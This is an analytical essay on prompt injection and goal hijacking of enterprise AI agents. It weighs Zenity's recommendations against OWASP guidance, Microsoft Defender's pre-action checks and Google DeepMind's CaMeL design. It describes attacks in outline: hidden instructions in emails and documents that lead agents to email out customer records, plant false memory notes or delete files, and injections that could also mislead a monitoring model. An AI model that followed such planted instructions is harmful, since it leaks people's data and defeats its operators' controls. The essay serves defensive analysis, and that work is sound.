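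Many of the initial hits were articles about prompt injection. Some of the genuine attempts were pranks, such as hidden text telling an AI assistant to change its tone. Others were meant to get assistants to recommend a business or to keep AI agents away from a site. A small number were meant to steal data, and some contained commands to delete all the files on the user's machine. These were mostly crude, and Google thought the deletion commands were unlikely to work. It did not see significant use of the advanced data-theft prompts that security researchers had published in 2025.

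Detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google takes this as a sign of growing interest and expects attacks to increase in scale and sophistication. The rise is limited evidence because it covers only three months and Google gives no absolute numbers. If the base was small, a 32% increase could be a few dozen pages.

However, the search could not have found most of the attacks that concern Underkoffler. Common Crawl contains no private inboxes, SharePoint forms or sales leads, and leaves out most social media. Searching for familiar phrases would also miss an injection that reads like ordinary office correspondence, the kind OpenAI considers most effective. Google's study is therefore decent evidence that attacks on the open web were still amateurish in early 2026, but it provides very little evidence about attacks on company agents.

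### An unreliable model in a safe system

The most serious objection to her conclusion is that an attacker gains little from hijacking an agent that can't do anything harmful, even if the first premise is right and the model may go on confusing instructions with data. A hijacked customer-service agent can't leak fifty customers' records if ordinary software lets it open only the record of the person who wrote in. OpenAI compares this to a human support worker, whose employer expects customers to lie and therefore limits the refunds any one worker can give.

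David C starts from a more pessimistic view but reaches a similar position. He wants designers to assume that the model is "inherently confusable" and to reduce both the likelihood and the impact of attacks. He writes that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

So the weakness could be permanent without making every agent dangerous. Underkoffler's conclusion holds for agents that read text from strangers and have broad powers to act, like the Copilot Studio and Agentforce agents that researchers got to email out customer records. It is much less convincing for agents with powers so narrow that a successful injection wouldn't be worth the attacker's effort.

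## Which defences does she recommend, and how well are they supported?

Underkoffler's advice is scattered over several posts for Zenity, often as a sentence or two under each OWASP risk. She recommends starting with an inventory of agents but doesn't put the other steps in a definite order. They are to cut the agents' permissions, monitor what they do, block actions that don't fit their purpose and verify the riskiest actions separately.

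### Finding the agents

In her inventory post for Zenity, Underkoffler calls for a constantly updated list of every agent in the company, including those the security team was never told about. She expects the list to include agents that comply with policy, known agents whose permissions or settings no longer do, and agents that nobody ever reviewed. The company then assigns each agent a named owner from the business, which creates accountability without spending on new tools.

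With an inventory, the security team would know that the customer-service agent exists and whom to call when it starts sending out customer records, though the inventory wouldn't stop the malicious email. The team might also find a prototype that a developer built six months ago and forgot, which is still running and has its access. This step needs little data to justify it, since nobody can restrict an agent they don't know about.

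The statistics she adds are weaker than the advice. She cites Entro Security's finding that 97% of "non-human identities", the accounts and keys that software uses to log in, have excessive privileges. Many of these belong to ordinary software, not agents. She also cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which more than 16% of organisations didn't track the creation of new AI-related identities. This is a real gap, but it doesn't establish the post's claim that "most organizations have no inventory" of their agents.

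Another figure is probably a mistake. Underkoffler cites IBM's 2025 report on data breaches for an average breach cost of $4.88 million at organisations that use AI extensively in security operations. But $4.88 million was the global average for all organisations in IBM's 2024 report. Even if the figure were right, it wouldn't be evidence that agents make breaches more expensive, because it would describe companies that use AI to defend themselves, and she gives no figure to compare it with.

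Her evidence that the programme works comes from Zenity's own customers. She writes that large consulting firms reduced security violations by 90% "in comparable timeframes" and automatically fixed 95% of the high-risk ones. She doesn't say what the timeframes were or how Zenity counted a violation. If a violation is a setting that breaks company policy, a 90% reduction is useful, but it doesn't measure how many attacks would still succeed.

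### Cutting permissions

In her OWASP post for Zenity, Underkoffler recommends least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task needs. She also wants companies to treat an agent's identity like a privileged service account, a powerful login used by software, which security teams monitor for as long as it exists.

For the customer-service agent, least privilege could mean a lookup tool that opens only the sender's own record. This limit is a hard boundary, meaning that ordinary software enforces it whatever the model outputs. Least privilege is the best-supported item on her list because it works even if she is completely right that models confuse instructions with context. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also lists least-privilege access among the established controls companies can use with agents.

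Permissions alone are not enough, since some jobs require broad access. An unsigned post from Zenity gives the example of a human-resources agent that may read the whole employee database. After an injection, the agent queries the records of people outside its assigned workflow, one at a time, without exceeding its permissions or triggering a volume alarm.

OWASP recommends least agency, which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* defines as giving agents only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. Underkoffler doesn't use the term in her OWASP post, and her colleagues make the longer argument for it. They suggest granting access only while a task needs it. When agents delegate work to other agents, they also propose a "decision budget", which limits the number of autonomous decisions allowed before a person has to renew it.

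Software could also give a single agent a budget, for example by letting the customer-service agent make three lookups per email before passing the case to an employee. That would be a hard boundary too, but an attacker could still get three records per email unless the company also limited which records the agent could open. Zenity's proposed measure of progress, the "least agency ratio", compares what an agent may access with how much of that it can act on autonomously. It is less useful so far because the post gives no formula or safe level.

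### Watching each step

Underkoffler wants companies to watch the steps an agent takes, including what it writes to memory. A check on memory writes could reject a planted note, such as the false one about the auditors' address, before it affected later jobs. If the agent had already saved the note, a record of each step would at least help the security team trace it to the email it came from.

Underkoffler makes her fullest case for monitoring in Zenity's *Why Detection?*, about a 2025 NIST working session on a cybersecurity profile for AI. She noticed that the more than 300 participants gave detection much more weight than those at a similar event in April had. She suggested this was because companies had begun to run agents in earnest. She argued that security teams would monitor agents better if they thought of them as closer to human users than to ordinary business software.

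The comparison is useful up to a point. Companies already look for odd behaviour in staff accounts, such as suddenly downloading thousands of files. But an employee's habits are fairly stable, while an AI customer-service agent's actions depend on each email it receives, so its normal behaviour may be harder to define.

She also admitted in that post that methods for detecting what agents are doing were "only just being truly developed". A few months later, in her OWASP post, she called runtime intent analysis "required". Both can be true, but together they mean she considers an immature technology essential.

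### Blocking and verifying actions

Underkoffler's main remedy for goal hijacking is runtime intent analysis, which means checking, while an agent works, whether its actions still serve its authorised purpose. The monitor should let the customer-service agent look up a late parcel, but stop it from sending fifty customers' details to an outside mailbox by blocking that tool call before it runs.

She also wants verification for actions that involve payments, approvals or exposure of data. She doesn't say who or what should do this. If it is a person, the company can't have them check every reply about a parcel, so verification works best for actions that are rare and have serious consequences.

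The person also has to know what they are approving. A hijacked agent might describe the fifty records as material for a routine audit, and Underkoffler warns that people trust agents too readily. LatticeFlow's *OWASP / Agentic Top 10*, which restates the list as controls that companies can check, sensibly recommends showing the approver a plain-language risk summary that the model did not write.

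### What OWASP recommends for goal hijacking

LatticeFlow condenses OWASP's advice on ASI01 into four controls:

- Treat all natural-language input as untrusted, and screen it before it can influence the agent's plans.
- Lock the agent's standing instructions, and require human approval for changes to its goals.
- Validate the user's and the agent's intent before any high-impact or goal-changing action.
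- Record the agent's normal behaviour, and raise an alert when it departs from that.

Underkoffler's advice covers intent and monitoring well but puts less stress on screening input and locking instructions. *OWASP ASI01*, by Bhavsar, Branconier and Lacey, gives a longer checklist that also includes least privilege and limits on where an agent can send data. All three work for Galileo, which sells monitoring for agents. The sending limits may be the most important omission from Underkoffler's post. A mail tool that could write only to approved addresses would stop the customer-service agent from forwarding records to the attacker even if every detector failed. She led the entry, so she presumably knows all this, and a post with ten short remedies has to leave things out.

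CSO Online's *Managing agentic AI risk* (2025) describes the OWASP list as immediately useful but in need of more detail on mitigation steps and on how likely the attacks are. The detail matters because developers can implement an instruction such as "treat input as untrusted" in ways that aren't equally reliable. A developer on DEV Community applies it to a health-tracking app by strictly validating the parameters of tool calls, which ordinary software can do. One of LatticeFlow's tests for the same control, designed for agents on a platform from Anthropic, checks whether the agent's standing instructions tell it to distrust input. A company could pass that test by adding a sentence to a prompt, but models don't reliably follow such instructions.

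OWASP also recommends an "intent capsule", a signed record of the agent's goal and limits that accompanies each cycle of its work. The signature makes tampering detectable, but each action still has to be checked against the record. The sample code in Adversa AI's *OWASP ASI01* checks whether the requested tool is on an approved list and whether the action matches a pattern that needs human approval. The customer-service agent is allowed to use both its lookup tool and its mail tool, so the theft would pass both checks unless someone had required approval for bulk lookups or outside recipients.

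### Is runtime intent analysis a soft guardrail?

The Decoder reports that Michael Bargury, Zenity's chief technology officer, calls soft guardrails "an imaginary boundary". These guardrails, which include changes to a model's training, statistical filters and instructions in the prompt, only make bad behaviour less likely. Zenity contrasts them with hard boundaries, such as blocking image addresses in Microsoft Copilot so that data can't leave through them. It adds that hard boundaries reduce what a product can do and that vendors often relax them under competitive pressure.

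By this standard, runtime intent analysis is mostly a soft guardrail. Ordinary software can block a tool call with complete reliability, but something must first judge whether the call serves the agent's purpose, and that judgement can be wrong. A fixed rule that forbids email to unapproved addresses doesn't depend on judging intent, even if the software applies it at the same moment.

Monitoring an agent's actions is probably still a better soft guardrail than filtering incoming text, because a harmful action can be easier to detect than a plausible lie in an email. For example, if an agent handling one late parcel is about to export fifty records, that is suspicious regardless of how the email was worded. The advantage shrinks when the harm looks like ordinary work, as when a hijacked purchasing agent ranks one supplier slightly too high.

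False alarms are the other difficulty. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 tool calls a day, one of which is malicious. A monitor that catches 95% of malicious calls and wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate ones will stop about 100 legitimate calls a day, so fewer than one in a hundred of its alerts will be for a malicious call. The company may then loosen the monitor or start ignoring it.

Underkoffler gives no error rates for runtime intent analysis. Bhavsar and colleagues admit that no detector catches everything and that attacks phrased in the jargon of a particular trade are the hardest to spot. They want a guardrail to reach an F1 score of at least 95% on a company's own data; F1 falls with both missed attacks and false alarms. But attackers adapt, so a high score on past examples may not last. Sophos, another security vendor, cites tests by Nasr and colleagues in which human attackers got past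 all 12 defences they tried. A convincing test of a runtime monitor would therefore have to let attackers adapt, though these results don't prove that runtime monitors would do as badly.

### Microsoft's check before each action

Microsoft sells a check of this kind for Copilot Studio through Defender, its security product. Before an agent uses a tool or searches its knowledge sources, the platform sends Defender the planned action, its parameters, the results of earlier steps and the context of the request. Defender then allows or blocks the action.

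Microsoft illustrates this with a finance agent that processes every message sent to an invoice mailbox. An outsider's email contains hidden instructions to search the agent's knowledge base for sensitive information and send it back. Defender blocks the search, so the agent retrieves nothing, and the security team gets an alert. In another scenario, a malicious employee plants instructions in a SharePoint document. The agent reads a confidential file that the employee can't open, and Defender intervenes only when the agent tries to email the contents out. This still prevents the theft, but preventing it depends entirely on that final check.

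One strength of the design is that a hijacked agent can't skip the check, because the platform requests it before every action. Galileo's open-source tool, by contrast, protects only the functions where a developer has added it. Blocking before the action also matters, because in the ShareLeak attack Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged a suspicious request but the data still leaked.

But Defender's verdict is still a judgement, and Microsoft doesn't explain in detail how Defender reaches it. Microsoft's scenarios are illustrations, not test results, and it gives no figures for missed attacks or wrongly blocked actions. If a language model makes the judgement, it may also have to read the attacker's email, and a well-written injection might then mislead Defender as well as the agent.

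Copilot Studio also has some hard boundaries. According to Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*, agents use predefined actions and can't change their own logic without being republished. An injection therefore can't make a support agent add a tool for forwarding logs to an outsider. These boundaries wouldn't protect the customer-service agent, because the attacker needs only the tools it already has.

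### Keeping untrusted text away from the plan

CaMeL, a design Google DeepMind published in March 2025, addresses Underkoffler's diagnosis more directly. It splits the work between two models rather than trying to make one better at distinguishing instructions from data. As Adversa AI describes it, a privileged model reads only the trusted request and writes a short program for the task. A second, quarantined model reads untrusted material such as emails but can't change the program. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks data flows that break the rules.

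For the customer-service agent, the program might find the sender's record, have the quarantined model draft an answer from it, and send the answer to the sender. The quarantined model would read the hidden paragraph about fifty customers but could not add a database query. It could still write a false or rude reply, so CaMeL protects the sequence of actions much better than the quality of the text.

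This is a hard boundary, and Adversa AI reports that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with formal security guarantees. Agents without this protection also fail at some tasks, so security doesn't account for all of the remaining 23%. The protection is likely to limit an agent most when its next step depends on something it has to read first. For example, an email might ask for a refund, report a fault or change an address, and the program would have to provide for each in advance.

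An employee who builds an agent in Copilot Studio or Agentforce can't easily rearrange it this way, because the platform sets how the model, data and tools fit together. But they can narrow the lookup tool's scope and restrict which addresses the agent can write to. Both steps would limit the damage from a malicious email that the monitor missed.
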